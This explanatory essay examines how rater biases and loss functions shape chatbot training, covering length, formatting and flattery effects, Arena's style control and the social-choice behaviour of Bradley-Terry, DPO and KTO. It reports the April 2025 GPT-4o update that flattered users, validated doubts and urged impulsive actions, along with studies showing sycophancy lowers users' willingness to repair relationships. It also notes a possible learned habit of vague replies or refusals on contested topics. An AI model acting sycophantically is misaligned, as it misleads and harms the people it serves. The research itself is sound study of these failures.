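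People also differ in how they view a loss. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, studied students who faced real incentives and losses. When the experimenters presented a payment as a loss, most of the students behaved as though they had worked out the net amount and judged that instead.

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, defend loss aversion against studies in which it disappears when the stakes are small. They argue that the definition used in those studies can confuse loss aversion with diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting. Higgins and Liberman, in a reply also called *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, agree with Gal and Rucker that loss aversion is less firmly established than most people assume, but maintain that reference points make people more sensitive to changes in value.

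The disagreement gives developers a reason not to apply one correction to everybody. Suppose a rater gives losses only 1.2 times the weight of gains, and the developer divides that by the median of 2.25. The corrected weight is 0.53, as though she minded losses about half as much as she enjoyed gains. An assistant trained on that weight would advise her to take an even chance of winning $60 or losing $100, a bet that loses $20 on average and that she would have refused.

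## Length, formatting and flattery as test cases

Developers know more about how length, formatting and flattery affect ratings of text than about how loss aversion does. Raters and voters often reward all three, and the effects have reached public leaderboards and at least one chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A developer who has to decide whether such a feature is a taste to serve or a distortion to remove can ask three things about it:

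- Would raters disown the feature's influence if someone told them about it?
- Does serving it harm other things they want?
- Does the preference disappear when the task is presented differently?

The endorsement test is whether raters would disown the influence. Questions about harm can reveal the kind of conflict that makes smoking a mistake for someone who wants to quit, and questions about presentation can show whether raters have a stable preference at all.

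### Varying one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the same answer that differed mainly in one feature, in order to separate a taste for length from a taste for the information that often comes with it. A language model rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less. The study compared these two rewrites with each other and left out the original, so any quirks of the rewriting should affect both sides.

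They did this with 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges chose between the versions. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time. The human majority chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, but it chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. These figures suggest that the reward models favored length and jargon more than people do, but not structure.

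Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, but the rate varied widely by feature. For the reward models, it was 12.6% for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. A model can conflict with the majority often without favouring the feature more than people do. The reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but conflicted with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs because they chose it on different pairs. The human verdicts are also noisy. For length, the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that only about one majority in six was unanimous.

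A reward model can learn a bias toward jargon that its raters barely have. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Where only one answer contained jargon, the raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, far more often than people did in the controlled test. One explanation is that jargon often comes with expert knowledge in ordinary data, and rewriting the answers for the test broke that link. A reward model trained only on the original choices can't separate the effects of the two, so it learns to reward jargon itself to some extent. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. In either case, a policy that adds jargon to raise its reward benefits almost nobody.

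In the length test, the rewriting model was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which amounts to asking for padding. People disliked the longer answers, which is good evidence that they don't want padding, but it doesn't show that they prefer short answers when a longer one contains more useful information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They added one of the features to rejected answers from the training data, then trained the models to score these altered answers below the ones that raters had chosen. On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For structure, the models chose lists about 10 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is within the margin of error, but it is what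 one would expect when a developer decides in advance that a feature is a bias and trains away a preference that the raters share.

### Style control on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. In 2024, its operators wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their response, a method called style control.

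The ordinary ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, with one strength for each chatbot in place of a reward for each answer. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + γ · style difference )

Here γ measures how much style affects votes. The regression estimates it together with the strengths, and the controlled ranking uses the strengths alone. For length, the style difference starts from

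(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and for very little when they have 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then put the features on a common scale. The others were the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, which chatbots produce with a simple set of formatting symbols called Markdown.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for the three kinds of formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of extra length on the common scale would therefore raise a model's chance of beating an equally strong rival from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for formatting rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, because formatted answers also tend to be long. Some rankings changed a good deal:

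| Model | Ordinary rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

People may like well-formatted answers because headings help them find what they need and numbered lists help them follow a recipe. If so, the controlled ranking removes something that voters value. The regression can't settle this, because γ has the same value whether voters find lists useful or lists merely make an answer look thorough. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here as much as it does to loss aversion.

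The estimate of γ may also include effects other than style. The regression can separate length from model strength only because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. But a model's answer to a particular prompt may be longer because it contains more useful content. LMSYS give the example of working through a reasoning problem step by step, which could make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then attribute some of the improvement to length. LMSYS therefore call their analysis observational and propose randomised trials.

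Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiment is close to such a trial. Arena voters favoured longer answers, but in most of the experiment's comparisons, the majority rejected the longer version. Added content could explain the difference. So could the task, since most people in the experiment had to justify their choice in writing and may have read more carefully than a casual voter. People favoured structure in both settings, even when they had to give reasons.

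Arena later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, using another language model to classify the tone of each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for these features lowered the rank of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. More surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask the chatbot to make fun of them. In those cases, subtracting the effect of a harsh tone would penalise a model for giving users what they requested.

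The operators have since changed which influences they adjust for. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 they went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the default for search-based answers, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, they began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. They found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had already been talking to, so they added a regression term for each effect.

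Correcting for the advantage of the left-hand side is easy to justify, but the case for correcting for the same-company advantage is less clear. That advantage could come from habit, but users might also like a reply that continues in the manner of the earlier ones, and some would stand by that preference. LMSYS acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Publishing the rankings with and without style control lets readers decide for themselves. A developer training a single chatbot has to decide for its users, because the chatbot must write its answers in some style.

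### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery has caused the best-documented failure in a deployed system. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

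OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

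Changing the weights of the reward signals can make a flattering answer beat a frank one, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on the ratings, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the different changes, so the role of the ratings remains uncertain.

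The company's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials rely on measures like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn more thumbs-ups would probably do well on them whether or not it gave better advice. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results and released the update.

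By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

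In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps if users eventually tire of flattery or discover how it has harmed them, as Liang and colleagues' shoppers discovered that a television lacked the feature they needed, but it helps much less if users never find out.

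### What agreeable answers do to the people who like them

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where people may well not find out. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models told the writer otherwise in 51% of cases on average.

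In their main experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that affirmed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and others to a version that didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier experiment with written scenarios found larger effects on people's judgement of the dispute.

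Cheng and colleagues also found that the affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This omission may cause the effect, and would make it hard for the user to notice, because the chatbot need not say anything false.

These results show a difference between two chatbots, and some of it may come from the other version making people more self-critical. Nobody checked who was at fault in each participant's own conflict, or whether people who said they intended to apologise did so. Still, the results are a reason for caution about using return visits to measure long-term satisfaction, because people wanted to go back to the chatbot that had made them less inclined to mend the relationship.

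People also choose such chatbots when they have tried the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance, and the order in which people tried the chatbots made no difference. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

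Users who post about chatbot flattery have thought about it more than most, and only some of them disown its influence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users write about sycophancy in ChatGPT. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern, for example that sycophancy encourages bad decisions. About 10% were positive, and some of these users compared the chatbot's validation to an accepted technique in psychotherapy.

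People can also know about an influence and still be swayed by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels of increasing severity. The strongest warned that the chatbot was sycophantic and that this could affect users' relationships and well-being. Labels that mentioned sycophancy changed how people saw the chatbot and made them less dependent on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

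A theoretical result suggests that better reasoning wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly and knows that the chatbot may be telling her what she wants to hear. She tries to work out both the truth and how sycophantic the chatbot is. Allowing for sycophancy makes her less likely to grow confident in a false belief, but some risk remains even when she knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its answers.

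The endorsement test is harder to apply to flattery than to the effect of answer order. A rater who learns that order affected her judgment can look at the pair again in reverse. But if a chatbot flattered her by siding with her in a quarrel, she may sincerely disapprove of the flattery once she learns of it and still believe she was right.

### Tired raters and familiar wording

The raters' working conditions could also influence what a chatbot learns. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the reader immediately and leave the advice until later. Suppose raters are normally evenly split, but 20% of judgements come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Then 53% of judgements favour that answer, and the reward model scores it about 0.12 higher than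 the alternative.

A small difference in reward can become a large difference in behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference model's probability · exp( reward / λ )

where λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With λ at 0.1, an extra 0.12 of reward multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3. If the two answers would otherwise have been equally likely, the policy now gives the comforting one 77% of the time. The same calculation applies to a small preference for length or flattery.

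Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also be under strain at the same time. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgements provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the bias harder to measure, but not larger.

This is still a hypothesis. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The paper proposes auditing, among other things, whether models trained on affected ratings become especially comforting on prompts about distress while staying normal on neutral ones. A more direct test would be to follow raters over time and see whether their preference for validation grows as they read more disturbing material, but only the companies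 have the records this requires.

Familiar wording is a subtler case. Raters may like a phrase partly because it is the usual one and takes no effort to read. Suppose this adds a bonus to the reward of

α · log( reference model's probability of the answer )

so that more typical text scores higher. Putting the bonus into the formula for the ideal policy raises the reference model's probability to the power 1 + α/λ. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the power is 3. A story opening that the reference model chose 70% of the time over an equally good alternative would then appear 93% of the time. The size of α is something that researchers can estimate from ratings, by taking pairs of answers that are equally correct and checking how much more often raters choose the more probable one.

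### Where the answers conflict

The table applies the three questions to each feature. Several entries are judgements about what raters would probably say, because researchers have asked them in only a few experiments.

| Feature | Would raters disown it? | Does serving it harm their other aims? | Does it vanish when the task changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Probably | Yes, it wastes their time | Largely, when people compare versions with the same content |
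| Lists and headings | Probably not | Sometimes, when an argument needs connected prose | Not when people give reasons, but probably when they listen to the answer |
| Flattery | Some would | Probably, for people seeking advice | Not when people try the alternatives |
| Familiar wording | Unclear | Yes, for people who want variety | Perhaps, when people judge several answers together |
| Strain on the rater | Almost certainly | Probably, since users' needs differ from a strained rater's | It should, when the same person is rested |

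Padding and strain are the easy cases because all three answers support removing their influence. A developer can correct for them by testing reward models on matched pairs, or by giving raters better working conditions and checking whether their choices change.

People's preference for lists and headings can depend on how an answer is presented. A reader who likes a numbered recipe on a screen would find the formatting useless if a voice assistant read it to her. Her preference on the screen still isn't a distortion, because she wants instructions she can follow, and the best way to provide them depends on how she receives them. When a preference shifts with the presentation, that counts against it only if the change leaves everything the person cares about the same, as swapping the order of two answers does. Developers should therefore train the model to use formatting where it helps, rather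 than to favor lists in every answer.

A rater who prefers the more familiar of two story openings may have made no mistake, and one familiar opening does her no harm. The harm appears when thousands of users ask for a story and receive nearly the same one. She wouldn't discover this by reconsidering her own choice, so each judgement could pass the endorsement test even though raters would object to the overall result. Raters could judge the loss of variety if they were shown ten stories from each of two models and asked which set they prefer.

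Flattery is the hardest case, because many people choose it knowingly and it still seems to harm them. Whether it harms someone depends on what that person wants. Most people presumably care about their relationships, but Cheng and colleagues measured participants' willingness to repair a relationship without asking whether they wanted it repaired. Someone who has left an abusive partner may need reassurance much more than encouragement to apologise. A method that automatically gives less weight to choices that seem biased would discount that person's preference too, unless its designers had planned for such cases.

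A developer may be able to give people what they like about flattery while still protecting them from it. The people who chose the sycophantic chatbot mostly wanted to feel understood, and a chatbot can show that it understands someone without telling them that they were right. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the chatbot sounded human or machine-like in their experiment with written scenarios, and affirmation had its effect in both styles. This suggests that the harm comes from the agreement rather than from a friendly manner. A developer could test this by rewriting the same frank advice in a warmer tone and checking whether users like it as much as flattery and still see the other person's side.

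## What standard losses do when raters disagree

Even if a developer removed every distortion from its ratings, some raters would still want detailed answers and others short ones. When a chatbot learns from all of their ratings, the usual loss functions settle such disagreements, although nobody designed them to. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, shows that a loss fitted to many people's judgements works as a voting rule, with the outputs as candidates.

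### How the Bradley-Terry model counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An output's Borda count is how often raters prefer it to another output, averaged over the outputs it could face.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose the developer knows what share of raters prefers each output to each other one, and the reward model can give every output any score it likes. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score of an output y is then proportional to

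average over z of [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − share of raters who prefer y to z ]

where z runs over the outputs that y could face. The first term in the brackets is the win rate that the model predicts. At the best fit the slope is zero, so each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. An output with a higher score also has a higher average predicted win rate, because σ rises with the score. Ranking outputs by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how often they actually win.

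The proof doesn't assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the Borda result as established.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The last column of the table gives the scores that minimise the loss, with A's score set to 0.

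| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Raters prefer A to each of the other options by 60 to 40, so A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it wins every head-to-head majority vote. But the reward model ranks B first. Its scores imply that raters would pick B over A 58% of the time, though only 40% do.

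Training the policy then magnifies the gap. In the ideal case, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give A or B would end up giving B about 95% of the time.

B is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics object that it rewards blandness, because an answer that many love and many hate loses to one that nobody minds.

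C's influence is harder to defend. Every rater thinks C is worse than B, so C cannot be the best answer. But if the developer leaves C out, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score.

### Which outputs the raters compare

The average win rate depends on which outputs the developer draws for comparison. Let c be C's share of those outputs, and count a comparison between an output and itself as a tie. B's lead over A in average win rate is then

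0.4 · c − 0.1 · (1 − c) = 0.5 · c − 0.1

so B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the outputs, and A comes first if it makes up less.

This is a practical problem for language models because they produce the same answer in many wordings. If one of ten sampled answers is a version of C, A ranks first. If the model then produces five paraphrases of C, six of the fifteen answers are versions of C and B ranks first, even though no rater has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues report that the standard loss is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and that reweighting it can help once someone has decided which answers count as close.

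The Borda result also assumes that the developer trains on individual judgements. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's verdict and treat the minority's as noise. The same loss then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, which is called Copeland's rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A replaces the Borda winner in first place.

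Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the raters who want A could claim to prefer C to B. If they all did so, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40% and A would win with 60%. Just over a third of them would be enough to make A win. Few paid raters are likely to try this, but an organised group of users could do it with the feedback buttons in a public chatbot.

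### How strongly raters feel

A comparison records which output a rater prefers but not how much it matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant information out.

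Say 80% of users are wealthier and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20%, low-income students, gain 20 units. Including the information is worth 3.2 units per user on average, yet it loses the vote by 80 to 20. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, including it would lose 0.6 units per user on average, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

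Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an output's Borda count equals its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings of all the outputs. A student who can't afford college without the grant and a student who is slightly bored by information about it therefore have the same influence if that information moves equally far up one ranking and down the other. This limits the power of people with extreme preferences, which the researchers say could be good or bad. It harms the low-income students, but catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

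In one simulation, each option had a quality between 0 and 1. If the quality was below 0.8, everyone got a value equal to it. If it was above 0.8, half of the people got twice the quality and the other half got nothing, so the average value still equaled the quality. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which measures how often an option beats the others, rather than the average value. An option with a quality of 0.79 wins 89% of the time, while a divisive option with a quality of 0.9 has a higher average value but wins only 50% of the time.

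If the disagreement is only random error, the Borda count causes much less trouble. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every output, under a mild further condition. Ordinary lapses of attention could roughly meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because the grant divides users far more than most other topics do.

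A standard loss can't distinguish disagreement between raters from a bias they share. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity, mood, biases and understanding of the instructions. If 60% of judgements favour an answer, it may be that 60% of raters always prefer it, or that every rater prefers it under 60% of wordings. The reward model learns the same score in both cases. A developer who wants to correct a bias but respect a disagreement therefore needs information that the pooled choices don't contain.

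Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling judgements made for different purposes. They used a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the answer pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful.

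| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves chose the harmful answer a quarter of the time, although raters asked about harm would presumably have rejected most of those answers. The raters didn't necessarily disagree, since they were answering different questions. But the reward model was trained only on their choices, not the questions, so it traded helpfulness against harmlessness at a rate nobody had chosen.

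### When all the raters agree

If every rater prefers one output to another, the preferred output has the higher Borda count, so a reward model that can set each output's score independently will rank the two correctly. Real reward models instead calculate every score from shared parameters, which lets them score outputs that no rater has seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that sharing parameters can make a model rank two outputs contrary to the raters' unanimous preference.

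Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which score an output by a weighted sum of its features. One way to build such a reward is to keep the features a language model has already learned and fit only the weights. They prove that for a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, there are cases in which everyone prefers one output to another but the fitted reward ranks the preferred output lower.

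A simplified version of their construction has four answers with two features, length and warmth, both measured relative to a short, plain answer. A 60% majority of raters likes both features but values a unit of warmth four times as much as a unit of length. The other 40% care only about keeping answers short.

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted score |
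|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly shorter and warmer | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers the last answer to the short one, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is shorter, but the fitted reward gives the last answer the lowest score of all. The long and medium answers differ only in length, and 60% of raters prefer the long one, so the loss gives length a positive weight. That comparison doesn't show that the majority cares much more about warmth than about length. The unanimous comparison does contain that information, but its two answers differ so little that it barely affects the fit.

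With the majority's weights, the model would have ranked all four answers as the majority does, including the last two, whose order everyone agrees on. Standard losses can therefore also fail a second requirement that Ge and colleagues examine, which is that the method should choose a ranking if a linear reward can produce it and a majority agrees with it on every pair.

In this example the mistake is tiny because the two answers are almost identical. If they differed ten times as much, the unanimous comparison would carry enough weight for the model to rank them correctly. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical, and they don't estimate how often such failures occur in practice. Still, they assume the developer has every rater's complete ranking, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't prevent the failure. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the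 result beyond linear rewards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another way to fit linear rewards, which breaks the two requirements less often than the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Richer features and circular majorities

An obvious remedy is to give the reward model richer features, so that it can tell more outputs apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that this solves one problem and exposes another. They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows every pair's true win rate, and split the difference exactly into two parts:

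excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss arises because outputs with identical features must receive the same score. The agreement cost arises when no set of scores can match the remaining win rates.

Their example has three answers, X, Y and Z. Raters prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two to one. This can happen even if every rater is consistent, for example if a third of them rank the answers XYZ, a third YZX and a third ZXY. For the model to predict that X beats Y two thirds of the time, X must score 0.69 higher than Y. Y must likewise score 0.69 higher than Z. But X then scores 1.39 higher than Z, so the model predicts that X beats Z 80% of the time, when it actually does so only 33% of the time. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

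Now suppose that the features can't distinguish X from Z. Averaged together, X and Z win exactly half of their comparisons with Y, so equal scores fit the comparisons as the features represent them. The cycle disappears and the agreement cost falls to zero, but there is now an embedding loss. Richer features that distinguish X from Z would remove the embedding loss but bring back the cycle and the agreement cost.

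Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls or stays the same as the features become richer, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. The same split applies to DPO. They tested reward models on synthetic data and three real datasets, using text features from two pretrained models, and found that the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

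The split shows that better features can't make a single score represent a circular majority, but the total loss in the example is the same with either set of features. More generally, richer features can't make the best possible reward model worse if they preserve every distinction the coarser ones made, because a model can still produce the old scores. If the loss is higher with such features, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

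Students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment usually corrected their own circular choices. But when a circle comes from pooling three groups of raters whose choices are each consistent, no rater has anything to correct.

### The majority's choice under DPO and KTO

DPO and KTO settle disagreements differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues compare them on a prompt with two outputs, where a share p of raters, more than half, prefers the first. Under the best DPO policy,

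odds of the majority's output = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β) · its odds under the reference model

If p is 60% and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. The minority's output will still be the more likely one after DPO if the reference model made it more than about 58 times as likely as the majority's. For example, if it was 100 times as likely before training, it will be about 1.7 times as likely afterwards. With only 55% support, the multiplier falls to about 7.

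KTO with equal weights has no such limit. Its loss keeps falling as the majority's output becomes more likely and the minority's less likely, so the best policy always produces the majority's output. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this gives KTO better worst-case outcomes when the data contains contradictory preferences. In practice, KTO's updates shrink as outputs move far from the reference point, so training may stop well short of that policy.

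KTO's behaviour is preferable if the reference model leans towards the minority's output because of a bad habit that most raters want removed. But if the raters have a lasting difference in taste, KTO's best policy always produces the output that 51% of them prefer, and the other 49% never get theirs. When the reference model gives both outputs equal probability and β is 0.1, DPO would produce the minority's preferred output about 40% of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as those based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.

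### Loss aversion as a supermajority rule

The theorem about KTO covers only equal weights. To see what loss aversion would change, let s be the share of an output's ratings that mark it desirable. From the KTO loss, with λ_D and λ_U as the weights on desirable and undesirable outputs, the output's average loss is

s · λ_D − [ s · λ_D − (1 − s) · λ_U ] · σ( β(r − z₀) )

KTO treats the reference point z₀ as fixed when it calculates an update. Training therefore pushes the output up only if the expression in square brackets is positive, which means that

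s > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

The reference point affects how much training changes an output's probability, but not whether it raises or lowers it. With equal weights, training raises the probability if more than half of the output's ratings are favourable. With the median loss aversion from 1992, the undesirable weight is 2.25 times the desirable one, so the threshold rises to 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

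When KTO's labels come from raters choosing between two outputs, the shares of raters choosing each output add up to 100%. If neither output has overwhelming support, the result depends on the weights KTO gives to desirable and undesirable examples.

| Undesirable weight divided by desirable weight | Support needed | When support is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 40% | Between 40% and 60%, training pushes both outputs up |
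| 1 | 50% | Training pushes the majority's output up and the other down |
| 2.25 | 69% | Between 31% and 69%, training pushes both outputs down |
| 9 | 90% | Between 10% and 90%, training pushes both outputs down |

The first row is the most gain-weighted setting that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for balanced data. In the third row, the bracket is 0.6 − 0.4 · 2.25 = −0.3 for an output with 60% support and 0.4 − 0.6 · 2.25 = −0.95 for its rival. Training therefore pushes both outputs down, and at the same distance from the reference point it pushes the rival down about three times as hard. The lost probability must go to other outputs, perhaps ones that no rater has seen. On a contested political question, the policy might learn to avoid both answers that raters preferred and instead reply vaguely or refuse.

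A parameter that Kahneman and Tversky introduced to describe one person's feelings about gains and losses therefore acts as a supermajority rule among many people. Anyone who thinks loss aversion is a genuine preference could defend this rule. If 60% of users gain 1 from an answer and the other 40% lose 2.25, the answer does more harm than good overall, and a system that serves people's feelings should avoid it. If loss aversion is a mistake, the developer should remove the extra weight. An answer then needs only a simple majority, so this one passes.

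Loss aversion alone doesn't support this defence. Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 2.25 compares each person's losses with that same person's gains. It doesn't show that one user's disappointment outweighs another user's satisfaction by 2.25 to 1, because the second user may care more about the answer. A developer may still have good reasons to demand broad support, for example when an answer could be dangerous, but the right threshold then depends on the danger and not on loss aversion.

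A developer can also end up with a supermajority rule without changing the weights. Suppose a chatbot collects thumbs up and thumbs down, and satisfied users are half as likely to press a button as dissatisfied ones. With equal weights, training pushes an answer up only if more than two thirds of its users like it.

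## Other ways to combine raters, and when to keep them apart

Developers can choose a voting rule deliberately instead of letting the loss function settle disagreements by accident. Two position papers from 2024 argued for this. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should borrow from voting theory. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues called for systems that reflect a range of views. Researchers have since proposed many rules. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) list 18 open problems across auctions, voting and alignment, and warn that properties such as proportionality are fragile when a system learns them from data.

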